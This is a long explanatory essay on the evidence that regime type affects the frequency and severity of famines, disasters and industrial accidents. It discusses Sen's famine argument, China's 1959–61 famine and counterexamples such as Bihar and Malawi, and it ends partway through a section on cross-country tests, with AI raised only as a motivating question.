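# Democracy, autocracy and catastrophe: the evidence from famine, disasters and industrial accidents, and whether it applies to AI

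## How regime type, frequency and severity are defined and measured

Political scientists and economists have studied for decades whether democracies suffer fewer or less deadly catastrophes than autocracies, and why. The economist Amartya Sen shaped the modern debate by claiming that no substantial famine has ever struck a democracy with a relatively free press, and later researchers studied whether democracies also fare better in earthquakes, floods, industrial accidents and epidemics. People now ask whether regime type also matters for artificial intelligence because most of the leading AI developers work in the United States or China, which have very different political systems. Some writers on AI risk argue that China's system makes a catastrophe more likely to begin there. How relevant the older evidence is to that argument depends a good deal on what the studies counted.

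### Regime type

Regime type is a state's position between closed autocracy and liberal democracy, judged by how its leaders are chosen and constrained. Most studies measure it with one of two datasets.

The Center for Systemic Peace, a research group in Virginia, compiles the older one, Polity. Its coders look at how a country recruits its executive, what limits the executive faces, and how open political competition is. They combine these into a score from -10 to 10. By the usual convention, which Our World in Data's *Democracy* (2024) follows, scores of -10 to -6 mark an autocracy, 6 to 10 a democracy, and everything in between an "anocracy", or mixed regime. The public data stop in 2018, and the project lost its US government funding in February 2020. The Center has since given the United States a score of 0 from 20 January 2025, an 8-point drop that moves the country from democracy to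 anocracy.

The newer dataset comes from the Varieties of Democracy project, or V-Dem, at the University of Gothenburg. Country experts, typically five or more for each question, rate things like media censorship, election violence and whether the legislature investigates the executive. The project turns their answers into indices from 0 to 1, each with a range of uncertainty. A companion scheme sorts countries into four classes, which Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, define roughly as follows:

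- Closed autocracy: no multiparty elections for the executive, and no basic freedoms of expression and association.
- Electoral autocracy: multiparty elections take place, but those freedoms, or the fairness of the vote, fall short.
- Electoral democracy: elections are free and fair, with satisfactory suffrage and freedoms.
- Liberal democracy: all of that, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties and equality before the law.

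Nord and colleagues classify China as a closed autocracy and the United States as an electoral democracy, the first time in over 50 years that the United States has not counted as a liberal democracy. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (plausible range 0.51 to 0.62), and they mark it as a borderline case that could belong to the higher class. V-Dem's Steering Committee endorses the main indices but not the four-class scheme.

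The two standard sources disagree about whether the United States is currently a democracy. This hardly affects studies of past disasters, since the country counts as a democracy in nearly all the years those studies cover, but it matters to anyone applying their averages for democracies to the United States in 2026.

The choice of dataset also affects how a result can be explained. V-Dem's classes include freedom of expression, while Polity does not score the press directly. If countries that V-Dem classes as democracies lose fewer people to floods, the cause could be elections, journalists or courts, and we can't tell which from the class alone.

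### The winning coalition

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, gives one reason to expect regime type to matter. A leader's winning coalition is the group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In most autocracies this is a small group, such as senior officers, party officials and a few business families. In a democracy it is a large share of the voters. Leaders can reward supporters with private benefits, such as cash or contracts, or with public goods, which reach everybody.

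The size of the group a leader depends on affects whether the leader spends money on public goods or on private payments. Suppose a government has $100 million, and a flood barrier at that price would be worth $50 to each resident. A leader who depends on 1,000 people can give each of them $100,000 instead, and none of them will prefer the barrier. A leader who depends on 10 million people could give each of them only $10, so they would prefer the barrier. The switch comes at a coalition of 2 million, where an equal share of the money is also $50. Public safety is often a good of this kind, and Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, gives flood protection as an example.

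Plümper and Neumayer (2007), in *Famine Mortality, Rational Political Inactivity, and International Food Aid*, apply much the same logic to catastrophe, but their version is less favourable to democracies than the bare theory. The people a disaster has spared have to pay for relief through taxes or higher prices, so any government, elected or not, may lose less support by doing nothing than by acting. Regimes differ in the kind of help they choose. An autocrat can protect the few affected members of the elite with targeted transfers and leave everyone else exposed. An elected government usually has too many affected supporters for that, so it tends towards measures that cover everybody, unless the victims are a very small share of the population.

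By this reasoning, a democracy can neglect a hazard that threatens only a small minority. An autocrat can protect the elite alone only if money can keep the hazard away from particular people. Where it can't, the theory gives much less reason to expect democracies and autocracies to behave differently.

### State capacity and income

A government may want to protect people but lack the state capacity to do it. State capacity is the ability to raise revenue, enforce rules and deliver services, and it can be high in an autocracy and low in a democracy. Persson and Povitkina argue in *Gimme Shelter* that democratic institutions are not enough to protect people from disasters where officials are corrupt or incompetent and planning is poor. Researchers on flood deaths also treat accountability, institutional quality and peace as separate influences, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo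 article *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods*.

A raw comparison of death tolls in democracies and autocracies would mix the effect of regime type with the effect of income. Rich countries can afford dikes, building inspectors and ambulances under any regime, and many rich countries are democracies.

The standard remedy is a regression that compares countries of similar income and capacity. But if democracy helps a country grow rich or build an honest civil service, holding those factors constant removes part of democracy's real effect. If they have other causes, leaving them out inflates the estimate of that effect. Strong and accountable government also often arise together. Tol's example is the Netherlands, which began its dike-building programme shortly after a new constitution in the late 1840s had created a central government that was both strong and answerable to a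 broad share of the population. That case cannot be used to separate the effect of the government's strength from that of its accountability.

Each observation in these regressions is usually a country-year, meaning one country in one year. A dataset can hold thousands of country-years but few changes of regime, because most countries keep the same regime for decades. When Tol compared each country only with itself over time, all the effects disappeared except those of income and the strength of the event, which he attributes to how little the other variables change. Most of the evidence on regime type comes from comparing different countries, where rival explanations are hardest to rule out.

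### From hazard to death toll

A hazard is a physical or technical event that could do harm, such as an earthquake or a reactor fault. Tselios and Tompkins, in *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, describe a disaster as what happens when a hazard meets a vulnerable society. A government can intervene at each of the several steps between hazard and disaster.

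The death toll from a disaster or accident depends first on how many people are exposed, which depends on where the state lets them build and where it licenses plants. It then depends on whether protections such as dikes, school roofs and pressure valves hold, which building codes and inspections are meant to ensure. If one fails, somebody has to detect the failure and tell those who can act. The disclosure lag is the time between an accident and its becoming known to the public or the responsible authority. The last stage is the response, which includes evacuation, rescue and medical care, and also clean water, since cholera and diarrhoea often arrive after the event itself.

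Regime type could plausibly affect any step. A free press shortens the disclosure lag, and officials who expect journalists and voters to blame them later have a reason to inspect dikes beforehand. Governments have little control over how often earthquakes happen, but they do influence the frequency of industrial hazards, because they help decide how many dangerous plants exist and how fast they are built.

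Researchers split the result of the chain into two quantities. Frequency is how many catastrophes occur per country-year or per unit of exposure, for example per plant per year. Severity is how much harm one catastrophe does once it has begun, usually counted in deaths. Over the long run,

deaths per year = hazards per year × chance that a hazard becomes a catastrophe × deaths per catastrophe.

Frequency is the number of accidents in a given period, and severity is the average harm per accident. A regime can affect one without affecting the other. In a hypothetical example, countries A and B each have 1,000 chemical plants and 20 serious explosions in ten years. The frequency is the same in both, at two explosions per country-year, or one for every 500 plants each year. In A, the alarm sounds at once and crews arrive within minutes, so an average explosion kills 5 people and injures 40. In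 B, the plant manager calls his superiors before anyone else and the alarm sounds hours late, so an average explosion kills 50 and injures 300. Over the decade, the explosions kill 100 people in A and 1,000 in B.

A's plants are exactly as likely to explode, though someone who saw only those totals might conclude that they are safer. A's whole advantage comes from the hours after the explosion, so it would have none against a hazard that did its damage in the first second.

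### EM-DAT and its entry rule

Most of the cross-country studies of disasters use the Emergency Events Database (EM-DAT), which the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters at the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium set up in 1988. It lists more than 26,000 events since 1900 (Delforge, Wathelet and colleagues, 2025, *EM-DAT*). About 64% come from natural hazards, and the rest are technological, such as transport and industrial accidents. The database excludes armed conflict and has always excluded pandemics, so it has no data on COVID-19.

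An event enters, under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- ten or more people died, including the missing;
- 100 or more people were affected, injured or left homeless;
- the government declared an emergency or called for international help.

Delforge and colleagues add that the staff want at least two sources before they publish an entry. The staff compile their data from material that others have already released. The news agency Agence France-Presse supplied figures for 9,366 entries between 2000 and 2023, far more than any other source, while reports from national governments supplied figures for 402.

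EM-DAT's threshold is low compared with the harms people worry about from AI, but it still excludes most harmful events. *Disaster Data's Shaky Foundations Undermine Relief*, an article by Matheus de Souza in *In Development*, compares EM-DAT with DesInventar, a database that national authorities fill in with no fixed threshold for inclusion. For Colombia between 1971 and 2002, EM-DAT lists 97 disasters and DesInventar lists more than 19,000.

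EM-DAT's entry rule distorts the comparison between the two invented countries. None of A's explosions qualifies, because each leaves 5 dead and 40 injured and no emergency is declared. All of B's qualify, so EM-DAT would show 20 disasters in B and none in A, and a difference purely in severity would look like a difference in frequency. If B's officials admitted to only nine deaths each time, understated the number of injured and kept reporters away, B's explosions would be missing from the database too. De Souza makes the same point about a government that admits to nine deaths. Declaring an emergency is also a political decision, and two independent sources are hard to find where the state controls the press.

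Prevention can distort measures of severity as well. Tol argues that as a government grows, it prevents more small disasters, so the disasters that still happen are worse on average. A country that had become safer would then look more dangerous if judged by severity alone.

Democratic governments misreport deaths too. After Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico in September 2017, the government reported 64 deaths, counting only people the storm had killed directly. A study it commissioned put the toll at 2,975 by including people who died in the following months as hospitals lost power and medicines ran out. Comparisons of this kind rely on excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would predict. Still, autocracies seem more likely to under-report. *The underreported death toll of wars* (2024) cites work by Drakos and Gofas on terrorist attacks between 1985 and 1999, in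 which highly democratic countries tended to over-report attacks and autocracies largely under-reported them. *Blessing or Curse of Democracy?* (2021) also reports COVID-19 undercounts that were often close to tenfold in the least democratic countries. Poverty adds to the problem, since Delforge and colleagues find that places like sub-Saharan Africa are often less well monitored whoever governs them.

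If autocracies hide more of their disasters, recorded frequency makes them look safer than they are. A finding that democracies have fewer recorded disasters would then hold despite this bias, but a finding that they have more may only reflect better record-keeping. Tol found that in EM-DAT, richer countries have fewer disasters and democratic ones have more. To get around the reporting bias, he used a dataset of events detected by seismographs, wind gauges and other instruments, whether or not anyone was hurt, and measured how often each event led to reported deaths. Democracy made no difference for four of the six hazards, but was associated with more safety in earthquakes and less in heat. This is a better test, but still an imperfect one because the data on deaths come from EM-DAT.

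## Sen's argument that democracies prevent famine

Sen (1999), in *Democracy as a Universal Value*, makes the most famous claim about regime type and catastrophe, that "no substantial famine has ever occurred" in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. He argues that these conditions together are enough to prevent famines, but doesn't claim that every autocracy has them.

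Sen's wording varied between publications. In *Insurance Against Famine* (1998), a newspaper article from the week he won the Nobel Prize in economics, he listed the settings in which famines have happened, including ancient kingdoms, colonies and modern dictatorships. In *Development as Freedom* (1999), he wrote that "there has never been a famine in a functioning multiparty democracy" (quoted in *Democracies and Famines*, 2016).

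The qualifying words in Sen's claim affect which famines count as exceptions. "Independent" excludes Ireland in the 1840s and India before 1947, because Britain ruled both. "Substantial" and "functioning" require judgement, and the claim becomes impossible to refute if a reader decides that a democracy was not functioning because it had a famine. The blog post *Sen on famines and democracy* (Daniel, 2005) raises this worry after noting that *Development as Freedom* lists Robert Mugabe's Zimbabwe among the functioning democracies. Daniel accepts most of Sen's reasoning but distrusts the slogan.

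### Entitlements

The claim grew out of Sen's earlier work on why people starve. *Poverty and Famines* (Sen, 1981) begins by pointing out that some people can starve even when their country has enough food. To explain starvation, Sen asks what food each person can get.

A person's endowment, x, is what they own, such as land, savings or just their ability to work. E(x) is the set of bundles of goods they can legally obtain by trading their endowment or using it to produce things. Sen calls E the "exchange entitlement mapping". Without charity, a person will starve if no bundle in E(x) contains enough food. This can happen because x shrinks, for example when a farmer loses his land or falls ill, or because E changes, for example when wages fall, food prices rise or jobs disappear.

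Suppose a farm labourer earns 10 coins a day, rice costs 2 coins a kilogram, and his family needs 3 kg a day. He can buy 5 kg, which is enough to feed them. If other people grow richer and bid the price up to 5 coins, he can buy only 2 kg, and his family goes hungry even though there is as much rice as before. If a flood ruins the fields and the landowner lays him off, he can buy none. A sharecropper, who receives a share of the harvest instead of wages, may be no richer in a normal year, but a jump in the price of rice doesn't hurt him in the same way.

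Sen uses the same reasoning to explain why rich countries don't have famines when millions of their people lose their jobs. Unemployment benefits guarantee those people a minimum income to buy food with, which the country's average wealth would not do by itself.

Sen began with the Bengal famine of 1943, in which two to three million people died, according to the economist Osmani. Sen held that the food supply had fallen little and that rural labourers had lost the means to buy food. Critics dispute his harvest data. *Academics contest Amartya Sen's "facts" on famine*, a web page by one of these critics, cites Omkar Goswami's 1990 recalculation of the crop as enough to overturn Sen's account. It also cites Tim Dyson's 1996 conclusion that falls in food supply probably contributed to all five famines Sen had studied.

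This dispute affects the kind of relief a government should provide. If food is available but people can't afford it, wages or cash may be enough. If there is too little food, somebody also has to bring it in. In both cases the government has to find out about the hunger in time and want to act, and Sen's argument about democracy concerns those two conditions.

Sen made that argument after *Poverty and Famines*. In 1981 he still cited China as a country that seemed to have eliminated starvation. *Hunger and Entitlements* (1987) described China's famine as almost certainly the century's largest and attributed its long duration to the lack of political pressure and independent media, citing an article Sen had published in 1983. *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), by Jean Drèze and Sen, covered both famine and everyday hunger. The United Nations (2008) quotes their distinction between famine,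 which involves acute starvation and a sharp rise in deaths, and chronic hunger, which persists from year to year. By the time Sen published *Development as Freedom* (1999), the claim about democracy had become the best-known part of the work.

### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Almost any government can prevent a famine cheaply if it tries.
2. A free press tells the government early that people are losing the means to eat.
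3. Elections, opposition parties and critical newspapers make it costly for leaders to let people starve.
4. So a functioning democracy acts in time, and no famine follows.

Daniel sets out the arithmetic behind Sen's view of what it costs to prevent a famine. Even a very bad famine rarely kills as much as 10% of the population. The people at risk are usually the poorest tenth, whose consumption may be only about 3% of national income. A famine takes away just enough of that consumption to push them below subsistence, so a government might replace what they lost with about 1.5% of national income.

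The usual method in India is to create public jobs that pay cash wages. Sen gives the example of Maharashtra in 1973, where food output and availability had fallen by considerably more than in most African famines. The wages let poor people buy some of the remaining food, so it was shared more equally.

This works if people starve because they have no money, which Sen calls a "pull failure". In what he calls a "response failure", people have money but traders don't bring them food, perhaps because a few merchants have cornered the supply. The government then has to move food itself, and a weak bureaucracy may not manage it. The low cost estimate therefore applies to a government that controls its territory and has some administrative competence. Daniel notes that people who quote Sen sometimes drop the word "functioning", and that barely functioning democracies have famines just as their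 neighbours do.

The premise about information is plausible because famines develop slowly. A harvest fails, prices rise and labourers lose work, and large numbers of people die only after that. Starvation also begins in particular districts and occupations, so a reporter can find early signs even though national food statistics may look normal while one group is losing its income. *Democracies and Famines* adds that openness lets citizens and the opposition see a harmful policy while there is still time to change it. It also cites a 1990 report in which the free-speech organisation Article 19 linked censorship to famine in China, Ethiopia and Sudan.

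Sen writes that a democratic government facing elections, opposition parties and independent newspapers "cannot help but make" an effort to prevent famine. But famine victims are usually a poor minority, and by Plümper and Neumayer's reasoning even an elected government may neglect them if they are few enough. Scott Martens, commenting on Daniel's post, observed that if 90% of the population didn't care that the other 10% were starving, democracy would not produce the threat Sen relies on. The argument works only if voters who are safe themselves regard mass starvation as a disgrace and will punish a government for it.

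The premises about information and incentives can each hold without the other. A ruler may know about a famine and have no reason to stop it. Daniel, drawing on Peter Griffiths's book *An Economist's Tale*, points out that rulers can even profit from a famine by trading on the price rises, or by waiting until people are dying on television, when foreign aid arrives as cash, which is easier to steal than rice. Another ruler might want to prevent a famine but not hear about it because officials are afraid to bring bad news. Democracies usually have both a press and elections, so we can't tell from a record of famine-free democracies which of the two contributes more to preventing famine.

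### India and China

Sen's main evidence is the contrast between India, which has had no large-scale famine since independence in 1947, and China, which had the deadliest famine on record in 1959–61. Both were poor, largely rural countries in the 1950s, and Indian harvests also failed repeatedly. (Some critics question the Indian record itself. Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, does so over Bihar in 1966–67, and others raise Malawi and Niger as exceptions elsewhere.)

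China's famine followed the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's campaign for rapid industrialisation and collective farming, which began in 1958. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of excess deaths ranging from 16.5 million (Coale, 1981) through 30 million (Banister, 1987) to 45 million (Dikötter, 2010). The estimates differ partly because researchers have to guess how many deaths local officials never recorded. The contrast with India holds even at the lowest figure.

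By the late 1950s the state controlled nearly everything that determined a villager's entitlements, in Sen's sense of the word. It had banned private grain trading and private stores, and stopped villagers from moving away. Around November each year, it took grain from the communal stores to feed the cities, to export and to build reserves. Communal kitchens served villagers what was left, so when a kitchen ran out they had almost no legal way to get food.

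Official figures overstated the harvest during the Great Leap Forward. The central government later blamed local leaders, saying their inflated reports had led it to take too much grain. This explanation conveniently shifted responsibility away from Beijing, but researchers have also found that ambitious provincial leaders contributed to the excessive procurement. They also attribute it to the government's preference for feeding the cities and its commitment to export targets.

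Meng and colleagues estimate that in 1959, after the state had taken its share of the grain, rural China kept enough for about 2,329 calories per person per day, almost three times the roughly 804 needed to survive. Even if the official data were somewhat wrong, the average villager should have lived, so the deaths must have come from a very unequal distribution of food between rural areas. Surprisingly, they also found that death rates were higher in regions that grew more grain per person.

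Their explanation is that the procurement system was progressive and inflexible. It was progressive because the state took a larger share from productive regions, and inflexible because the state set each region's quota in advance, based on past harvests, and could not easily change it when the harvest failed.

A hypothetical example shows how this could starve people in the better farming regions first. Regions A and B have equal populations. The state expects A to harvest 300 kg of grain per person and B 180 kg. It plans to leave everyone 150 kg, so it sets quotas of 150 kg per person for A and 30 kg for B. Then both harvests fall by a quarter, to 225 kg and 135 kg, and the state collects the full quotas anyway. A keeps 75 kg per person and B keeps 105 kg. The survival requirement of 804 calories a day comes to about 82 kg a year. People therefore starve only in A, although it grew far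 more food than B. If the state had taken the same total but set the quotas according to the actual harvests, everyone would have had 90 kg.

They roughly calculate that this mechanism accounts for 32 to 43% of the famine deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes, such as the policies of the Leap and the zeal of local leaders. They cite a study by Kung and Chen that attributes about 16% of the deaths to political radicalism.

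These findings support Sen. China had enough food on average, and his entitlement theory allows for famine in those conditions. Beijing also took too much of the food, partly because it did not know, or did not respond to, how bad the harvests were. Meng and colleagues attribute the rigid quotas to weak state capacity and to political tensions that made communication difficult. Free newspapers could have reported empty communal kitchens, but information alone would probably not have been enough. When Mao's defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Leap to him in 1959, Mao dismissed him, and no opposition party or election could hold Mao to account for ignoring the warning.

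The timing also fits Sen's argument. The harvest fell in autumn 1959, and death rates peaked in early 1960. The government began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, using up 30 million tons of reserves, and China became a net importer of grain. Sen's statement that the policies went uncorrected for "three full years" is a little too strong, since the retreat began sooner, but the government held those reserves while people were starving.

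But China differed from India in more than its lack of elections, which weakens the comparison. Its centrally planned food system had abolished the ordinary ways people cope with a bad harvest, such as storing grain, buying it elsewhere or leaving to find work. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of the century's famine deaths happened in non-market economies, including the Soviet Union in 1932–33 and North Korea in the 1990s. These were all autocracies as well, so we can't easily tell how much of the death toll came from censorship and unaccountable leaders and how much from central planning. Perhaps only an unaccountable government could impose such a system and keep it going while millions died, in which case central planning would be one of the ways autocracy causes famine deaths. But a dictatorship that leaves food markets alone might still be much less dangerous than Mao's China.

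China has also avoided famine since 1961 without becoming a democracy. The state kept the procurement system largely unchanged but cut its share of the harvest from almost 30% in 1960 to around 10% by 1965. An autocratic government was therefore able to correct its policy, though only after millions of people had died. This is consistent with Sen's argument, because he never said that autocracies can't prevent famine.

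### Everyday hunger

Sen himself stressed that India, though it had prevented famine, had a much higher death rate than China in ordinary years. He put the rates in the 1980s at around 12 per 1,000 people a year in India and 7 in China. Applying the difference to India's 1981 census, he calculated that India would have had about 3.3 million fewer deaths a year at China's rate. He took the toll of the Chinese famine as 29.5 million, so by his reckoning India's higher ordinary mortality caused as many extra deaths about every nine years as the whole famine had caused in China.

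The calculation is rough, because crude death rates depend on a population's age as well as its health, and the famine toll is uncertain. India would take nearly 14 years to match a toll of 45 million, but only five to match one of 16.5 million. On any of these figures, judging the two countries by famines alone would miss most of the avoidable deaths.

Sen credits China's advantage to the government's delivery of health care and food, not to greater wealth, and points out that much of the gain in life expectancy came before the market reforms of 1979 raised food supplies. But Sri Lanka, which held competitive elections, did about as well. Its death rate fell from 20.6 to 12.6 per 1,000 during the 1940s, when it greatly expanded medical care and introduced free or subsidised food for everyone. By 1985 its life expectancy was 70, against 69 in China. So democracies can reduce everyday mortality,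 but they don't seem to do it as reliably as they prevent famine.

Voters who won't forgive a famine tolerate chronic hunger, even though it kills more people. This can't be because the chronically hungry have fewer votes than famine victims. Sen cites, with some doubts about its method, a World Bank estimate that 51% of people in low-income countries did not get enough calories for an active working life. A drought usually threatens far fewer people with starvation.

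Chronic deprivation persists in democracies partly because it is hard to see. At the death rates Sen used, an Indian village of 1,000 people would have 12 deaths a year and a Chinese one 7. The five extra deaths might be a baby with diarrhoea, a woman in childbirth and three old people with infections, spread over the year. They look like ordinary misfortunes, and the village would probably never have known a lower death rate. A famine is sharply different from what people expect, so journalists can report it as an event and the opposition can ask who let it happen.

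Famine can also be relieved faster than chronic hunger. A government can open public works within weeks, and voters can see whether people are still starving. Chronic hunger depends on wages, clinics, clean water, schooling and how families divide food between boys and girls, and improving all of these takes years. Sen mentions the left-wing government of West Bengal, which had carried out by far the largest land redistribution in India and run regular food-for-work schemes. The results were still unclear after a decade. Politicians may face re-election before anyone can show that heavy spending on such a programme worked, and voters are unlikely to blame them for any particular death if they neglect it.

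Even information about hunger can be missing in a democracy. When Drèze (2013) wrote a newspaper column on mass undernutrition in India, the country had not had a comprehensive nutrition survey since 2005–06, and that survey had found no significant progress over the previous seven years. Drèze called the passivity of both the government and the country about undernutrition more shameful than the hunger itself.

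## Counterexamples and statistical tests of the famine claim

Sen's critics also dispute the record on famine, citing several crises in which people starved in countries with competitive elections. Other researchers have compared famine deaths across a hundred or more countries. The arguments over individual cases are mostly about whether the crisis was a famine and whether the country was a functioning democracy.

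### Bihar, 1966–67

Bihar, a state in eastern India, suffered a severe drought in 1966. Nine of its 17 districts produced less than half their normal output of food, according to Myhrvold-Hanssen. One survey found that average intake fell from 2,200 calories per person per day to nearly 1,200, while a more cautious one put it at 1,450 in the worst-hit areas. Landless labourers suffered most, as Sen's entitlement theory would predict. In moderately affected areas they ate 141 grams less cereal a day than farmers did, compared with 28 grams less in the least affected areas.

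The number of deaths is much less certain. Registered deaths rose to 13.9 per 1,000 people in 1967, from about 10 in a normal year. Plümper and Neumayer apply the official excess of 1 death per 1,000 in 1966 and 3.5 in 1967 to a population of roughly 50 million, and get 50,000 to 175,000 extra deaths. The two rates are for successive years, so if both are right, the total is 225,000. But the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna thought the registration data were too poor to establish excess deaths or to rule them out. They trusted the infant mortality figures more, and those rose more in the districts with the worst drought.

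The elected governments responded slowly. Plümper and Neumayer draw on the political scientist Paul Brass, who found that politicians used the crisis to gain advantage over one another. The Congress party ran both the central and state governments, but the central government at first refused to accept how serious the shortage was. The state government would not declare a famine before an election, which it lost. Its successor declared a famine on 20 April 1967. Bihar eventually received about 2.5 million tons of grain, half of what it had asked for, and most of it came from the United States.

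Newspapers had publicised the crisis, so the government did not lack information. The approaching election seems to have given the state's leaders a reason to play down the hunger, and the central government could win without the votes of the people affected.

The dispute over Bihar is about whether a famine occurred, since nobody disputes that India was a democracy. In a 1989 book with Sen, Drèze listed Bihar among the threatened famines that public action had prevented. In his own later chapter he was more cautious, and wrote that there was "precious little evidence" for official claims that nobody had starved.

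### Malawi, 2002

Malawi held its first multiparty election in 1994, after a long dictatorship under Hastings Banda. Maize supplies more than 60% of the country's calories, and floods in early 2001 cut the maize harvest by around 30%. The price of maize then rose by 340%. Rubin (2008), in *The Malawi 2002 Famine*, describes people eating sawdust and wild roots and mobs killing suspected crop thieves.

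Stephen Devereux, a famine researcher, has given three very different estimates of the death toll. In 2002 he suggested 1,000 to 3,000 deaths, and in 2004, with Paul Howe, 300 to 500. In 2007 he and Zoltan Tiba scaled up local surveys to reach a range of 46,000 to 85,000. One of these surveys found that 122 of 19,752 people in 43 villages had died of hunger-related causes, a rate that would mean some 68,000 deaths in a country of about 11 million. This method does not measure excess mortality, because it includes some hunger-related deaths that would have happened in an ordinary year. Rubin concludes that the excess was in the thousands.

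Malawi seems to have had both safeguards in Sen's argument, elections and a free press. International observers had judged the 1999 election substantially free and fair. The country had many newspapers, some of them hostile to the president. The state did control the main radio stations and the only free-to-air television channel, and supporters of the ruling party attacked journalists over other stories, but Rubin found no sign that anyone censored reports of the hunger. The agriculture minister warned foreign donors about the shortage in August 2001, months before the worst of it. A former deputy minister worried openly that the government would struggle to win votes in 2004 if it handled the crisis badly.

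The government lacked the means to act. Foreign aid paid for more than 40% of its budget. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and the European Union had urged it to cut its grain reserve from 175,000 tons to about 60,000 and use the proceeds to repay debt. Officials sold the entire reserve, and politically connected buyers allegedly resold much of it at a profit. Donors who distrusted the government then withheld money, including $47 million from the IMF. As late as January 2002, the American-funded famine early-warning network still expected Malawi to have a food surplus, because it had accepted inflated figures for the cassava harvest.

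Rubin compares this with the drought of 1991–92, when Banda was still in power. The maize harvest fell by about 60%, twice as steeply, and reserves were also inadequate, but no famine followed. The difference was food from abroad. Malawi received 234,000 tons of cereal aid and imported 347,000 tons of maize in 1992, compared with 48,000 tons of aid and 10,000 tons of imports in 2002.

So an autocracy prevented a famine, while a democracy facing a smaller shock did not. This undermines Sen's premise that almost any government can prevent a famine cheaply if it tries. Foreign donors made some of the most important decisions in Malawi, and Malawians could not vote them out. Because the donors behaved so differently in the two cases, the comparison doesn't show that elections made things worse.

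### Niger, 2005, and north-east Nigeria, 2016

In Niger, President Mamadou Tandja denied that there was a famine, telling the BBC that his people looked well-fed. Rubin contrasts this with the early warnings from Malawi's ministers. The press had made the crisis known, but the president could still refuse to recognise it. The case is hard to assess because researchers have not agreed on a national death toll. Niger's democracy was young, but the main dispute is again about whether the crisis was a famine. Brookings' *Democratic governance is critical to averting famines in Africa* lists it as one, whereas Our World in Data's *Famines* (2013) uses it as an example of a food crisis in which relief tends to prevent a marked rise in deaths.

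Whether Nigeria is a counterexample depends on the definition of democracy. The jihadist group Boko Haram destroyed farms and markets in the north-east and blocked aid. Raffael Hueberli, writing for the World Peace Foundation at Tufts University, blames a delayed response for thousands of preventable deaths, but there is no exact toll. V-Dem classed Nigeria as an electoral democracy at the time, but its elections and press worked poorly in the north-east, where people were starving. The army controlled journalists' access, reporters faced threats, and Hueberli argues that local minorities such as the Kanuri had little say in federal decisions.

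### When a narrower definition empties the claim

Brookings defends Sen by pointing out that most African countries are still consolidating their democracies. This is reasonable if we can tell whether a democracy is consolidated before a famine starts. Otherwise it is the circular defence that Daniel warned about in his blog post. Someone who says that Malawi wasn't a functioning democracy in 2002 should be able to cite evidence other than the famine, such as state control of radio, and apply the same standard to poor democracies that avoided famine.

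The word "famine" causes a similar problem. Our World in Data counts only famines that killed at least 1,000 people. On its list since 1860, three were in countries with a Polity score above 5: one on St Lawrence Island in Alaska in 1878–80, one in the Indian state of Maharashtra in 1972–73, and one in southern Sudan in 1988. Bihar is not among the three. Alex de Waal does include Bihar in the World Peace Foundation's *Famine in the Dark* (2025), and calls it a clear exception to the pattern in India.

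Since the 2000s, UN agencies have used the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a common system for grading food crises. It classifies an area as in famine when at least a fifth of households face an extreme lack of food, more than 30% of people are acutely malnourished, and hunger kills at least two people in every 10,000 each day, or four in every 10,000 children under five. Health surveys that deliberately sampled the worst-hit communities in Malawi found about 1.9 deaths per 10,000 people a day in the six months to March 2002, and 1.96 in the six months after that. The rate for children was 3.9. These rates were just below both death-rate thresholds.

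Bihar's registered death rate in 1967 works out at only about 0.4 per 10,000 people a day. But that is an average over the whole state and year, and the IPC classifies much smaller areas. The death rate could have reached the threshold in some districts for a few months without showing in the average.

These borderline cases weaken the slogan more than the reasoning behind it. If Sen's claim is that democracies have never had a famine, a single case refutes it, and its defenders have to argue over every definition. The weaker claim that democracies have fewer or less deadly famines can withstand a few exceptions and can be tested statistically.

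### Autocracies that prevented famine and the political contract

Kenya avoided famine during a severe drought in 1984, when Daniel arap Moi ran a one-party state. Drèze and Sen credit the government's fear of unrest and some democratic features that Kenya had even then, including elected members of parliament and a partly free press. Moi could also secure his position by feeding the cities and the central highlands. His case shows that leaders can have a strong incentive to feed people without facing a competitive election.

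De Waal (2000), in *Democratic Political Process and the Fight Against Famine*, explains such cases with the idea of an anti-famine political contract, meaning the pressures and procedures within a state that oblige its government to prevent famine. A ruler may choose to feed people, as Moi did, but that relief is a privilege the ruler can withdraw. A contract exists only if the people can enforce it, which requires something like democracy. De Waal thinks a popular movement usually also has to demand protection from famine as a right and force a reluctant government to accept it, because elections and newspapers don't create a contract by themselves.

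India is his main example. Nationalists had made Britain's failure to prevent famines a central argument against colonial rule, so governments after independence staked their legitimacy on doing better. In *Social-Contract and Deterring Famine* (1996), de Waal even argued that Sen's observation held only in India, because of this history.

The theory explains why two democracies might treat hunger differently, and it predicts that a country with a contract will be safer than one with elections alone. But outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a contract exists. Devereux and Tiba say that Malawi never had one. Rubin thinks it probably did, since the constitution obliged the state to secure access to food, an anti-corruption bureau investigated the sale of the grain reserve, and the president replaced the minister responsible. If we infer from the famine that Malawi had no contract, the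 theory becomes as hard to refute as the claim about "functioning" democracy.

### What the cross-country tests found

Plümper and Neumayer ran the best-known statistical test, on 130 developing countries from 1972 to 2000. They took counts of famine and drought deaths from EM-DAT and filled a few gaps from Devereux's work. Only 35 of roughly 2,300 country-years had any famine deaths. Fewer than 1,000 people died in 23 of these, and at least 100,000 died in five.

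Nine of the 35 famines were in countries that Plümper and Neumayer counted as democracies, meaning those with a Polity score above 6. Slightly under a third of the countries were democratic. If country-years divide in the same proportion, there were about 1.2 famines per 100 country-years in democracies and 1.7 in the rest. If the risk had been the same everywhere, we would expect 11 or 12 of the 35 famines in democracies, so this small difference could easily be due to chance.

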